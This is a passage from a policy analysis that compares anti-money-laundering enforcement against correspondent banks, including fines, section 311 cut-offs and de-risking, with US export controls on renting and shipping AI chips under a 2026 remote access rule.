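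An ownership check should have raised questions even earlier, when Megaspeed first placed an order. It also mattered more in law, because a Chinese parent would have made the shipments illegal without a licence, but it was much less likely to produce an answer. In September 2026, after two years of official investigation and a good deal of journalism, C4ADS could say only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. A seller who asked in 2023 would probably have received a chart of Singapore companies.

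Asking Megaspeed to name its end users would have taken less work than searching records in two countries. Apex was already paying around $14 million to $16 million a month for computing services in late 2024, so an honest list would have included it. But the supplier would then have needed to ask Apex who was behind its account, and might have learned only the name "Alibaba". A contractual right to ask would have helped after delivery, especially if it covered logins as well as the location of the machines. Such a right is useful only to a supplier that already has a reason for suspicion, and the best reason available was the source of Megaspeed's money.

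Even a truthful answer in 2024 would have left a supplier unsure what to do next. An American bank that couldn't explain a customer's money would have had to consider filing a suspicious activity report. Nvidia, Aivres and the landlords had no equivalent procedure, and a lawyer, if asked, would probably have told them that Alibaba could rent chips in Malaysia.

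## Penalties, cut-offs and whether they deter

US authorities have two main ways to make banks look into people they don't deal with directly. They can fine or prosecute a correspondent that failed to check its respondents, usually years after the payments went through. The Treasury can also use section 311 of the PATRIOT Act to cut a foreign bank off from the dollar system, which can ruin it within days. Export law gives the Commerce Department rough equivalents of both powers over companies that sell or host AI chips.

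### Five banks that paid

HSBC's American bank cleared dollars for its sister bank in Mexico, and apparently trusted it because they had the same parent. From at least 2006 to 2009 it gave Mexico its lowest risk rating, so it did not monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, and drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. The parent company knew that the Mexican bank's controls were poor but did not tell the American bank. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion in 2012, which also settled older sanctions violations. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charges for five years while a monitor oversaw the bank's improvements.

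BNP Paribas deliberately hid its customers from American banks. Its Geneva subsidiary held accounts for nine Arab banks, and a compliance officer warned colleagues in August 2005 that those banks used the accounts only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks. American banks could not see the Sudanese banks behind these "satellite banks". The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* puts the total moved for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban parties between 2004 and 2012 at more than $8.8 billion. BNP pleaded guilty in 2014, and New York's bank regulator made it part with 13 employees and barred the business lines at fault from clearing dollars through New York for a year.

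The New York branch of Habib Bank, a Pakistani bank, handled nested business that its managers knew nothing about. Almost a quarter of the branch's transactions involved one Saudi bank, Al Rajhi. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, explains that Al Rajhi was also using its account at Habib's head office to clear payments for its own affiliates, including branches in Malaysia and Jordan. The customer file did not mention this, and the monitoring software did not detect it. Examiners also found 855 alerts that staff had dismissed in batches without review, according to Clifford Chance's *Habib Bank to Pay $225M Fine and Close Its New York Branch* (2017). Habib paid the $225 million fine and gave up its New York licence.

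Deutsche Bank noticed the risk but kept the accounts open. It scored respondent banks from one to ten, with ten the riskiest. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2020) records that Danske's Estonian branch scored eight in 2007, nine in 2009 and ten in September 2010, five years before Deutsche Bank closed the account. In November 2013 a compliance director drafted a memo concluding that there was a "basis for closure". He apparently never sent it, and two weeks later he argued for keeping the account while reducing the risk. The bank wanted to protect its wider relationship with Danske and believed it could control the problem.

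The same order covers FBME, a bank run from Cyprus with a Tanzanian licence. Deutsche Bank cleared $618 billion for FBME and identified 826 suspicious transactions from 2008 onwards. In 2007 it asked who owned one of FBME's offshore customers. FBME replied that it knew, but that Cypriot law barred it from saying. Deutsche Bank flagged another of that customer's transactions three years later and still kept FBME as a client. The US government eventually determined that the owner was a Russian businessman affiliated with a Syrian research facility that developed non-conventional weapons. The case strongly supports ending a relationship when a respondent won't identify a customer's owner.

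The department faulted Deutsche Bank for having no specific criteria for ending a correspondent relationship. A respondent could therefore receive the highest risk rating without any set consequence. A compute provider that scores its resellers for risk could easily make the same mistake.

Danske was the respondent bank, and its offence was lying to its correspondents about its customers and controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks* reports a forfeiture of $2.059 billion, with a credit of about $850 million for payments to other authorities.

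| Bank | Conduct | Penalty | Sum | Other remedies | Basis of liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | 2006–2010 for the failed checks | 2012 | $1.9 billion | Monitor, charges deferred for five years | Wilful failure to keep adequate controls |
| BNP Paribas | 2004–2012 | 2014 | $8.97 billion | Guilty plea, partial suspension of dollar clearing | Knowing and wilful violation |
| Habib Bank | From 2006 | 2017 | $225 million | New York licence surrendered | Inadequate controls |
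| Deutsche Bank | 2004–2015 for the two respondents | 2020 | $150 million | Existing monitor kept on | Inadequate controls |
| Danske Bank | 2008–2016 | 2022 | $2.06 billion | Guilty plea, outside expert | Intent to deceive US banks |

Habib's failures dated back to 2006, according to the regulator's press release, reprinted in The Asian Banker's *Department of Financial Services fines Habib Bank and its New York branch*. A 2017 order required the monitor at Deutsche Bank, according to Willkie's *Deutsche Bank settles AML failings with New York state regulators* (2020), and the $150 million settlement also covered the bank's handling of Jeffrey Epstein's accounts.

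In every case, the penalty came at least six years after the conduct began. It came two years after the conduct ended for HSBC and BNP, five for Deutsche Bank and six for Danske.

### What the authorities have to prove

The most demanding standard is actual knowledge. Prosecutors had to show that people at BNP knew they were moving money for sanctioned parties, and that people at Danske knew their answers to American banks were false. Such knowledge is hard to prove unless somebody has written it down. BNP's compliance staff did so repeatedly, and the bank continued the business even after its own lawyers said it was illegal.

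Courts can treat **wilful blindness** as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if he believes something is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. If a manager at the regional bank thought the importer's $900,000 was probably drug money and told staff not to ask, he could be liable as if he had known. If the possibility never occurred to him, he would not be wilfully blind, however careless he was.

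Officials accused HSBC of turning a blind eye, and prosecutors charged it with wilfully failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and to examine its foreign affiliates. They therefore had to prove that the bank had wilfully neglected its own duties, which is easier than proving that anyone there had recognised a Mexican trafficker's payment.

Failure to keep adequate controls is the easiest violation to prove. New York's regulator did not need to show that any payment was criminal or that anyone at Habib or Deutsche Bank knew of a crime. The evidence was in the banks' manuals, customer files and alert logs, which supervisors have the right to inspect. In the FBME case, the regulator still penalized Deutsche Bank, although it said it had not found that the bank knew at the time about most of the alarming owners behind FBME's customers.

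The drawback of an easy standard is that regulators can punish firms for untidy records as well as for real danger. US agencies proposed in 2026 to focus more on "significant or systemic" failures and less on isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). That seems sensible, although a single overlooked nested account could reasonably fall into either category.

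### Cutting off a foreign bank

Section 311 requires much less proof than a prosecution. FinCEN, which exercises the power for the Treasury, needs "reasonable grounds" to conclude that a foreign bank is of "primary money laundering concern". It must consult the State Department and the Attorney General, and consider how much legitimate business the bank does. It can use information it never publishes.

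FinCEN can then choose from five special measures. Four require American banks to keep extra records or report more about the foreign bank's business. The fifth prohibits American banks from holding correspondent accounts for the foreign bank, or sets conditions on those accounts. A rule imposing the fifth measure normally also requires American banks to take reasonable steps to stop the foreign bank from using someone else's account.

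That last part was essential for ABLV, Latvia's second-largest bank, because it had no American correspondent. It reached the dollar system entirely through nested accounts at other foreign banks, according to FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2018). FinCEN found that ABLV's executives had made money laundering "a pillar of the bank's business practices". ABLV itself rated about 90% of its customers as high-risk, and most of those were shell companies. Some payments were for parties connected to North Korea's missile trade.

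FinCEN published the proposal on 16 February 2018 and invited comments until 17 April. Within a week, on 23 February, the European Central Bank determined that ABLV was failing or likely to fail, because customers were pulling out their money and the bank was losing access to dollars. It withdrew ABLV's licence in July. FinCEN dropped the proposal six years later because the bank was in liquidation, according to FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2024).

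The Treasury has since gained a faster version for cases involving synthetic opioids, with no required comment period. It first used this in June 2025 against three Mexican institutions, CIBanco, Intercam and Vector, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN’s 311 Action Targets Swiss MBaer and High-Risk Financial Crime* (2026). The Treasury twice postponed the compliance date for American firms, finally to 20 October. By then there was little left to cut off, because Intercam and Vector had sold most of their operations within three months and CIBanco was heading for liquidation, as Mexico Business News' *Mexico’s IPAB Starts CIBanco Payouts Following License Revocation* reports. Such an order is "an existential threat the moment it becomes public", Craig Timm, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

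A mistaken finding would do as much damage as a correct one. Latvian authorities later examined ABLV's records and found evidence that supported FinCEN's conclusions, but the bank would still have failed if they had found nothing. A bank can sue, as FBME did, but few could survive long enough for a court victory to help them. Crowell & Moring (2018), a law firm, noted that the two uses of the power before ABLV had ended in FinCEN's favour.

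### Do fines change what banks do?

Deutsche Bank's record is the obvious reason to doubt that penalties deter. The Federal Reserve fined the bank $58 million in 2015 and $41 million in 2017 over its sanctions and money-laundering controls, according to RegReport (2023). New York penalized it in 2020. In 2023 the Federal Reserve fined it another $186 million, including more than $140 million for violating the two earlier orders and $46.2 million for its relationship with Danske, Compliance Week reports. The bank blamed its "historic tardiness" in meeting its commitments, according to Willkie (2023).

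Habib was also under an order when examiners came in 2016, and had not made the extensive improvements it required. The Manhattan district attorney's office had been settling sanctions cases with other large banks over the same conduct since 2009, but BNP, whose case was the office's seventh, continued its Iranian business into 2012. Cyrus Vance, the district attorney, said in 2014 that the seven cases had fundamentally changed how all banks worked. He may be partly right, but he was not a neutral judge of his own office's work.

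Some critics say that a bank facing fines hires staff and writes procedures, because examiners can count these, but makes the same decisions as before. Deutsche Bank's dealings with Danske fit this description fairly well. It raised Danske's risk score, reviewed the relationship every year and sent a director to Estonia to train the staff, but parts of the review form repeated that nothing had changed since the previous discussion. National Bank of Pakistan is a weaker example. It more than tripled the compliance staff for its New York branch between May 2020 and November 2021, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr, but regulators found the programme inadequate in their 2020 examination, before many of the new staff had arrived.

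The sums may also be too small. HSBC's $1.9 billion was about a month of its pre-tax profit for 2011. MLex's *Deutsche Bank's Epstein, Danske settlement flashy for regulator, relatively cheap for bank* (2020) called the New York fine relatively small for a repeat offender. What matters for deterrence, though, is how the penalty compares with the profit from the particular business:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > profit from the business

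Deutsche Bank handled about 2.1 million transactions for FBME and Danske Estonia. If it earned $10 on each (an invented figure, but probably not wildly wrong), the accounts brought in $21 million. The New York fine and the Danske part of the Federal Reserve's fine together came to about $196 million, though some of that was for the bank's dealings with Jeffrey Epstein. By this estimate, the fines were several times what the accounts earned, and would have deterred a bank that expected to be caught. But a bank that cared only about money would still have kept such accounts if it expected fewer than one in nine to lead to a penalty like this.

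None of this measures how banks would behave without penalties. Regulators publish orders about banks that fail again but not about banks that improve, so the public record makes fines look less effective than they are. The experiment with shell-company providers gives some indirect support for deterrence. Firms became more careful when an email mentioned the American tax authority but not when it mentioned international law, which suggests that fear of a particular enforcer has some effect.

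JPMorgan may have felt that fear. It had dropped FBME, Danske's Estonian branch and Epstein before Deutsche Bank got into trouble over all three, as Berthelsen (2020) points out. This probably saved JPMorgan from a penalty of its own, but the money kept moving through New York at another bank. A fine that deters one correspondent may only send the customer to the next. (Some banks went further and dropped whole groups of customers.)

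### Did cut-offs work better?

Cut-offs worked faster than penalties. Deutsche Bank had kept FBME as a client through ten years of warnings, but decided to drop it within three days of FinCEN's notice. Latvia banned most business with shell companies about two months after the ABLV notice, then passed a series of reforms to its anti-money-laundering law. FinCEN credits the reforms with substantially reducing the foreign deposits that had worried it.

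The notice can't be the only cause, because foreign deposits had been falling as a share of the Latvian total since 2016, and Latvia's regulator had begun its own reforms in 2015. The effect of FinCEN's action is even less clear in the case of MBaer, a Swiss bank. The Swiss regulator revoked MBaer's licence on 6 February 2026, almost three weeks before FinCEN proposed to cut it off, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*.

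A cut-off is also fast only after the government decides to use it. FinCEN's account of ABLV's conduct goes back to payments in 2012 and a huge theft from Moldovan banks in 2014, so the bank had years to do harm before the notice destroyed it in a week. Section 311 shortens the wait between accusation and punishment, but someone still has to find out what the bank is doing.

A cut-off is also hard to use on a large institution. When prosecutors decided not to take HSBC to trial, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division said "Our goal is not to bring HSBC down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case*. He was worried about the wider economy. ABLV and CIBanco were small enough for the economy to absorb their loss. New York's one-year suspension of part of BNP's dollar business is probably the better model for a large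 institution, because it hurt BNP without threatening the whole bank.

### Export penalties and AI chips

Export law has several standards too. The Commerce Department can generally impose a civil penalty for an unlicensed shipment even if the exporter did not know it needed a licence. Only a wilful violation is a crime, and it can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Two settlements with smaller suppliers differ in what the government said the supplier knew. Coastal sold about $400,000 worth of cleaning brushes to factories of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, between 2021 and 2024, partly through distributors. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, reports a penalty of $1.7 million, at least partly suspended, although the government itself said that Coastal had no formal compliance procedures or did not know about the licence requirement. AOS supplied power components that reached Huawei in 2019,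 and the government determined that it knew or had reason to know of a violation in eleven shipments, according to Baker Botts.

The remote access rule is more lenient than the rule Coastal broke because it applies only to a party with "knowledge", so a host that was honestly deceived has not violated it. Commerce expects hosts to investigate their customers, but skipping the checks seems to matter mainly as evidence that a host chose not to know. The easiest violation to prove against banks, failing to keep adequate controls, therefore has no full counterpart for compute. The January 2024 proposal would have created one by requiring written identification programmes.

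The Commerce Department's biggest recent penalty was for chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, used its Korean subsidiary to send 56 shipments to SMIC between November 2020 and July 2022, according to Hoodline (2026). The company argued that final assembly in Korea had turned the tools into foreign products, but the government disagreed. In February 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a penalty of about $252 million. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum, and came three and a half years after the last shipment. The company also has to carry out audits and certify the results.

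Nearly all of the Bureau's 2026 fines that Kharon reviewed in the spring involved supplies to SMIC. In one that is relevant to data centres, a European company paid $1.5 million in January over an unlawful transfer of chipmaking equipment within a foreign country, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Commerce would depend on the same power to penalise in-country transfers if the Dublin firm gave the Shenzhen developer access to chips already in Norway.

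In cases involving AI chips, the government has mostly prosecuted individuals. In March 2026 it charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to smuggle servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that the hardware was worth about $2.5 billion and that the government had not accused Super Micro. About $510 million worth allegedly reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, according to Converge Digest. The trial is set for 2027, and an internal investigation has cleared Super Micro's chief executive (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). In a separate Texas case brought by the U.S. Department of Justice, one defendant was awaiting sentence and two were in custody in January 2026.

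Investors reacted much faster than the courts. Super Micro's shares lost more than $6 billion in value the day after the charges, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). A listed company has good reason to fear such a loss even if it is never fined, but a privately owned reseller with two employees does not.

No data centre seems to have been publicly penalised so far for renting AI chips to a restricted company. Renting was mostly legal until 19 November 2026, so the lack of penalties is little evidence of how strictly Commerce will enforce the new rule.

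### Cutting off a data centre

Commerce can stop the supply of chips to a company by putting it on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed, or by issuing a denial order, which bars the company from taking part in exports of American goods. Commerce suspended its denial order against Applied Materials on condition that the company pays the settlement and keeps to its terms. A law firm writing on LexBlog calls an active order "effectively the death penalty" for a company that depends so heavily on exports. Under the remote access rule, data centres that miss the February licence deadline face the vaguer threat of "future export restrictions".

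These resemble section 311 in that one government decision binds every supplier, even those that have never heard of the target. They can also frighten lenders and landlords, as the Megaspeed listing did. The important difference is that a bank needs its correspondents every day, while a data centre already has its chips. ABLV could not do its dollar business once its correspondents left. If Commerce cut off the owner of the Norwegian block, the 16,000 chips would keep running and could still finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months.

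A supply cut-off is a serious threat to a host that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but a much weaker one to a reseller that wants a single big contract. To stop a training run in progress, the government would need the owner to suspend the developer's access or the landlord to turn off the power. Commerce can quickly issue a temporary denial order when it expects a violation, but this too restricts dealings in controlled goods and does not end the developer's access to the chips.

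Commerce might also hesitate to use its strongest powers against the largest providers. Hospitals, banks and government agencies rely on these providers' machines, so cutting off a provider would cause the kind of wider damage prosecutors feared in the HSBC case. A suspended order or a limited ban on taking new foreign customers would be a more credible threat.

### A penalty after the model exists

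A fine for money laundering arrives late, but the authorities can sometimes take back part of the money, whereas nobody can take back a trained model in the same way. If the Dublin firm's customer finishes a dangerous model in 2027 and Commerce fines the American company in 2032, the fine won't remove the model.

It may do even less than that suggests, because the compute needed to train a given model falls over time. At the rate assumed earlier, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2027 would take about 4×10^23 in 2032, which 1,000 H100s could supply in twelve days. By the time the penalty came, many more developers could train an equivalent model.

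The fine could still have prevented the run, if the American company had expected it in 2027. Delay makes this less likely. Suppose a seller makes a profit of 20% on an illegal sale, and the penalty is the maximum of twice the sale's value. The seller loses on average if the chance of being caught is above 10%. If the penalty comes five years later and the seller can earn 10% a year on its money in the meantime, the chance has to be above 16%. At a 50% profit, the figure rises from 25% to 40%. (The law sometimes allows a larger penalty on small sales, and managers may fear prison more than any fine.)

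So late penalties can deter an established provider that expects to be in business in 2032, has a share price to protect and needs a steady supply of chips. They would do little against a front company that will close when the lease ends, or a developer in a country that would never extradite anyone. In the Norwegian case, the best target is the American company, which could refuse the lease or insist on knowing who would use the chips.

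Regulators could also penalise poor controls before anything went wrong. New York did not need to find money laundering to act against Habib. An inspector could ask a provider for its file on the Dublin firm in the first month of the lease, when there was still time to stop the training run, and treat an empty file as a violation in itself.

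## De-risking: when providers drop whole groups of customers

A correspondent bank that fears a fine can check its respondents more carefully, or it can stop serving them. Regulators call it de-risking when a bank ends or refuses business with a whole class of customers, such as every bank in one country, instead of assessing each one. Most of these customers may be honest, but they all lose the service because the bank has decided that identifying the honest ones would cost more than it earns from the group.

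### Why a bank drops an honest customer

Suppose a correspondent bank in New York has a small respondent that has never handled a criminal payment and never will.

- The account brings in $100,000 a year.
- Checking the respondent and reviewing its alerts costs $75,000 a year.
- The bank thinks there is a 0.01% chance each year that the account will lead to a $500 million fine, which works out at $50,000 a year on average.

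100,000 − 75,000 − 50,000 = −$25,000 a year

The bank closes the account even though it has found nothing wrong and doesn't expect to. It could be mistaken about the risk, since nobody can really tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.005% chance, and at 0.005% the account would break even.

Correspondent banks drop small respondents first because much of the cost of checking a bank is the same whatever its size. Suppose a large respondent brings in $1 million a year, costs $150,000 to check and carries an expected loss of $250,000, five times that of a small respondent. The correspondent still makes $600,000 a year from it.

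Respondents in poor countries tend to bring in less revenue because they send fewer payments, cost more to check because their customers' records take longer to verify, and look riskier because of their country's reputation. If the bank in the example put the chance of a fine at 0.02%, it would expect to lose $75,000 a year instead of $25,000.

The bank could raise its fees, as some banks do. But a respondent with few payments has few customers to share the increase, and if the fees rise far enough it will give up the account. The bank could also try to keep the safest respondents in a risky country and drop the rest. That would mean paying for the checks it is trying to avoid, so dropping every respondent in the country is cheaper.

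The calculation leaves out losses to the importer and the respondent's other customers, because those losses do not appear in the New York bank's accounts.

### How many relationships disappeared

The number of active correspondents fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, and by 2020 it was about a quarter below its 2011 level. These figures come from a Bank for International Settlements series based on data from Swift, the network that carries most payment messages between banks in different countries. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) shows that the value of payments rose while the number of correspondents fell. The business was therefore becoming more concentrated among fewer correspondents.

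In 2015, the World Bank surveyed banks and their supervisors about the decline. About half of the national banking authorities reported a decline, as did three quarters of the large international banks, which were closing the accounts. The Caribbean seemed to be the worst-affected region. The International Monetary Fund reported that by mid-2016 only two of Belize's nine banks, holding 27% of the banking system's assets, still had correspondents offering full services.

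The Pacific islands have done even worse over the longer period, losing correspondent relationships at about twice the global rate between 2011 and 2022, according to the World Bank. A country there may have only a few banks, and some of its families depend on money from relatives in Australia or New Zealand.

These counts overstate the harm in some places and understate it in others. A German bank with thirty correspondents can lose ten without its customers noticing, but a bank in Samoa that loses its last one can no longer make dollar payments on its own. Bank mergers also reduce the count, even when no bank has refused anyone service.

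*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence of harm to ordinary businesses, using data on severed correspondent relationships and firms' exports in emerging Europe. When a local bank lost its correspondents, the firms that banked with it exported less, and some stopped exporting. Selling more at home made up for only part of the loss, so the firms' total revenue fell and they employed fewer people.

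Banks with poor controls might also have struggling customers, whose exports would have fallen anyway, so the study focused on relationships that correspondents cut because of stricter enforcement against financial crime. That enforcement had little to do with how any particular exporter was doing. Exporters in emerging Europe can often move to another local bank, so the harm could well be greater in places like Belize, where exporters had very few banks to choose from in 2016.

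### Low profit, conflicting rules or fear of fines?

Banks, regulators and researchers have disagreed about the cause of de-risking. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) named profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions. After the 2008 financial crisis, large banks had to hold more capital and dropped many lines of business that earned little, whether or not they carried a risk of money laundering.

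But a bank calculates profit after paying for compliance, so low profit partly reflects the high cost of checks. Conflicting rules add to that cost. A correspondent may have to ask who owns a respondent's customer when local privacy law forbids the respondent to answer, as FBME said Cypriot law did. The dispute over "know your customer's customer" (KYCC) also raised costs, because banks unsure how much to ask had to budget for asking a lot.

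Fear of fines is harder to measure because banks don't record it in their accounts. Rice and colleagues found that correspondents had withdrawn more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. Fear of fines would produce roughly this pattern, although the high cost of checks in those countries could also explain it. The timing also fits, since HSBC paid its $1.9 billion in 2012 and BNP Paribas its $8.97 billion in 2014.

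De-risking may have no single cause. In the invented calculation, the bank would keep the account if the fear of a fine disappeared, if the checks cost half as much, or if the respondent brought in $30,000 more. In a survey, the bank could truthfully give the fear of a fine, the cost of the checks, or the low revenue as its main reason.

### Where the payments went

People still needed to send money after the accounts closed. A local bank that loses its account in New York usually looks for a larger bank in the region that has kept one. The local bank then becomes a nested bank, like the importer's bank in the earlier example.

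The New York bank used to have a file on the local bank that listed its owners and auditors and perhaps included notes from a visit. If a payment looked odd, an analyst could ask the local bank directly. Now the analyst has to go through the regional bank, which may be slower to ask and has its own account to protect. The New York bank still handles the same $40,000 but knows less about where it came from.

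Money-transfer firms, which send small sums for migrants and their families, often had no larger bank to turn to. In a 2015 World Bank survey for the G20, 28% of these firms and 45% of their agents said they could no longer get banking services. In February 2015, a Californian bank that had handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia closed the accounts of the firms that sent them.

The US Government Accountability Office studied the consequences in 2018. It interviewed 12 firms that sent money to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal or Somalia, and all of them had lost accounts or had restrictions placed on them. Nine had started moving some of the money outside the banking system, for example by using cash couriers. A courier who flies out with $300,000 leaves one customs declaration instead of the several hundred transfer records a bank would have kept.

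The Accountability Office also found that the Treasury lacked suitable data to assess how much money had moved to such channels, so it is impossible to say how much the authorities could no longer track. Closing accounts may also have stopped some crime, since cash is slow, bulky and easy to steal. But payments to Somalia were probably harder for investigators to trace in 2018 than in 2012.

### Getting banks to come back

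In October 2014 the FATF said that banks should assess customers case by case instead of dropping whole classes of them, and warned that closures could push people into less regulated channels. It followed this with a statement on KYCC in 2015 and guidance on correspondent banking in 2016, but the number of correspondents kept falling. The decline slowed towards the end of the decade, but by then banks had already closed many of the least profitable accounts.

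Clear guidance can reduce the cost of checks if banks believe it. If it halved the $75,000 in the example, the bank would make $12,500 a year and keep the account. But a statement from a body that has no say in whether the bank gets fined will not persuade a compliance department that has read about BNP's fine to halve its checks.

In February 2025 the FATF revised Recommendation 1, on assessing risk, so that measures must be "proportionate" to the risk and countries must encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. This is stronger than a clarification because the FATF assesses countries against its Recommendations, so a country's assessment could now suffer if its supervisors demand too much. In June the FATF also published new guidance on financial inclusion. It is too early to tell from the data on correspondents whether these changes have worked.

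The US Treasury's 2023 de-risking strategy, which Congress had asked for, identified foreign banks with few transactions, small money-transfer firms and charities working in dangerous places as the customers most affected. It recommended that supervisors apply the rules more consistently, and that the government review how much notice banks give before closing an account and help foreign banks improve their controls. None of these recommendations required a bank to serve any customer. The agencies' 2026 proposal to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures would do more to limit de-risking, if they adopt it, because it would directly reduce banks' fear of fines.

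Later American action on account closures was meant to protect customers at home. President Trump's executive order of August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, directed regulators to stop citing "reputation risk" as a reason for banks to avoid a customer. It also directed them to look for banks that had refused people over their politics, religion or lawful business. The order may help a business such as a gun shop, but it was not aimed at helping foreign banks keep their correspondent accounts, though correspondents might worry slightly less about their own reputations as a result.

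The most direct remedy has been to subsidize the service. In 2024 the World Bank approved $68 million to help eight Pacific countries keep their correspondent banking connections, partly by arranging a backup provider. A subsidy raises the provider's income from the account, which guidance can't do, but it has to continue for as long as the account would otherwise lose money.

### The first weeks of the remote access rule

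Compute providers now face the same choice between checking a customer and dropping it. The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so there are only about two weeks of evidence, most of it from unnamed people who talked to reporters.

The rule requires licences for data centres that serve companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. It also restricts shipments to five countries that Washington thinks are likely smuggling routes. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, explains that advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. This applies even if no Chinese person or company will ever use the chips.

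Banks reacted before the rule was in force. The government announced it on Monday 16 November, and by Wednesday bankers had frozen work on a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud. The Singapore firm planned to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre and rent them to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. According to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026), five lenders discussed pulling out or not joining. Aolani said it was working with regulators and expected to deliver the project in compliance with the rule.

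Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on 26 November. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relays that Dell and Supermicro told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not release their orders. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The New York Times also reported the halt, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). The digest adds that one executive told the Financial Times there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence.

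By late November Bloomberg had found banks holding back billions of dollars in loans connected to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, in a report that El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) carried in Spanish. 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, describes what happened to four of them:

- **Bridge Data Centres, $6.6 billion:** lenders delayed their due diligence.
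- **Aolani, $480 million:** banks had further questions.
- **Digital Halo, $372 million:** one bank dropped out.
- **A data centre in Thailand, $300 million:** a private credit fund withdrew its support.

These come to about $7.8 billion, the total for four delayed loans in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Nobody had reported a cancelled deal by then. Bridge accounts for about 85% of the money. It had been one of Megaspeed's landlords, so its lenders had reasons for caution that would not apply to most borrowers.

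The largest estimate of the disruption is from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. On 4 December it estimated that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or cancelled since the rule, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. The total is useful for judging how much business the rule has affected, but it is a poor measure of harm because it counts delays and cancellations together. A project that starts three months late costs its owner some interest, while a cancelled one may never happen. The total also presumably includes Chinese companies' leases, which the rule was meant to stop.

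### What the law required and what firms added

The rule allows shipments to Southeast Asia and rentals to Chinese companies only with a licence. A company without one has to wait, so some of the pauses were just compliance with the rule.

Banks also have a legal reason to be careful. Export law already prohibited anyone from financing a controlled item knowing that a violation had occurred or was about to occur. But a lender that waits for the Commerce Department to decide on a licence has not financed anything illegal, and the law does not require it to leave the deal.

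| Reported action | What the law required | What went beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia halts servers for four countries | A licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US | Holding back exempt buyers' orders, if the halt covered them |
| Sellers refuse chips to firms that rent any capacity to Chinese companies | A licence once a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to such companies | Refusing all smaller rentals |
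| Lenders freeze the Aolani loan | Licences for the chips and for ByteDance's use of them | Thinking about leaving before Aolani could apply |
| Lenders question the Zankore loan | A licence to ship chips to Indonesia | Little that is clearly due to caution |

The second row is the clearest case of de-risking. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that companies selling Nvidia's chips would not supply a "neocloud", a newer cloud company that mainly buys Nvidia chips and rents them out, if any of its capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule's remote access provision would let that neocloud rent the equivalent of about 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. The sellers have replaced a limit with a ban, probably because a promise to have no Chinese customers is easier to check than the amount a customer uses.

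Zankore is harder to classify. It is an Indonesian neocloud that the telecoms company Indosat is developing with Nokia and Nvidia, and it arranged to borrow up to $3.1 billion in September. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, says Zankore's lenders now want to know whether anyone can legally ship the chips to Indonesia, and what would happen if the US delayed, refused or withdrew a licence. The lenders' plan to sell parts of the loan to other banks has stalled.

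As with correspondent banks, more than one cause can stop a deal, and a new rule is the most convenient one to mention. Faisal (2026), in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*, reports that the lenders had already missed an end-of-October target before anyone had seen the rule. They were also still settling the terms on which Nvidia would buy any capacity that Zankore couldn't rent out.

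AsiaOne reports that lenders have also asked whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian neocloud, needs a licence for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. South Korea is not among the five countries, so the answer depends on how much computing power Xiaohongshu would get. PaleBlueDot wants about $600 million for the project, enough to buy many times 760 H100s, so it almost certainly needs a licence.

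### Conditions instead of an exit

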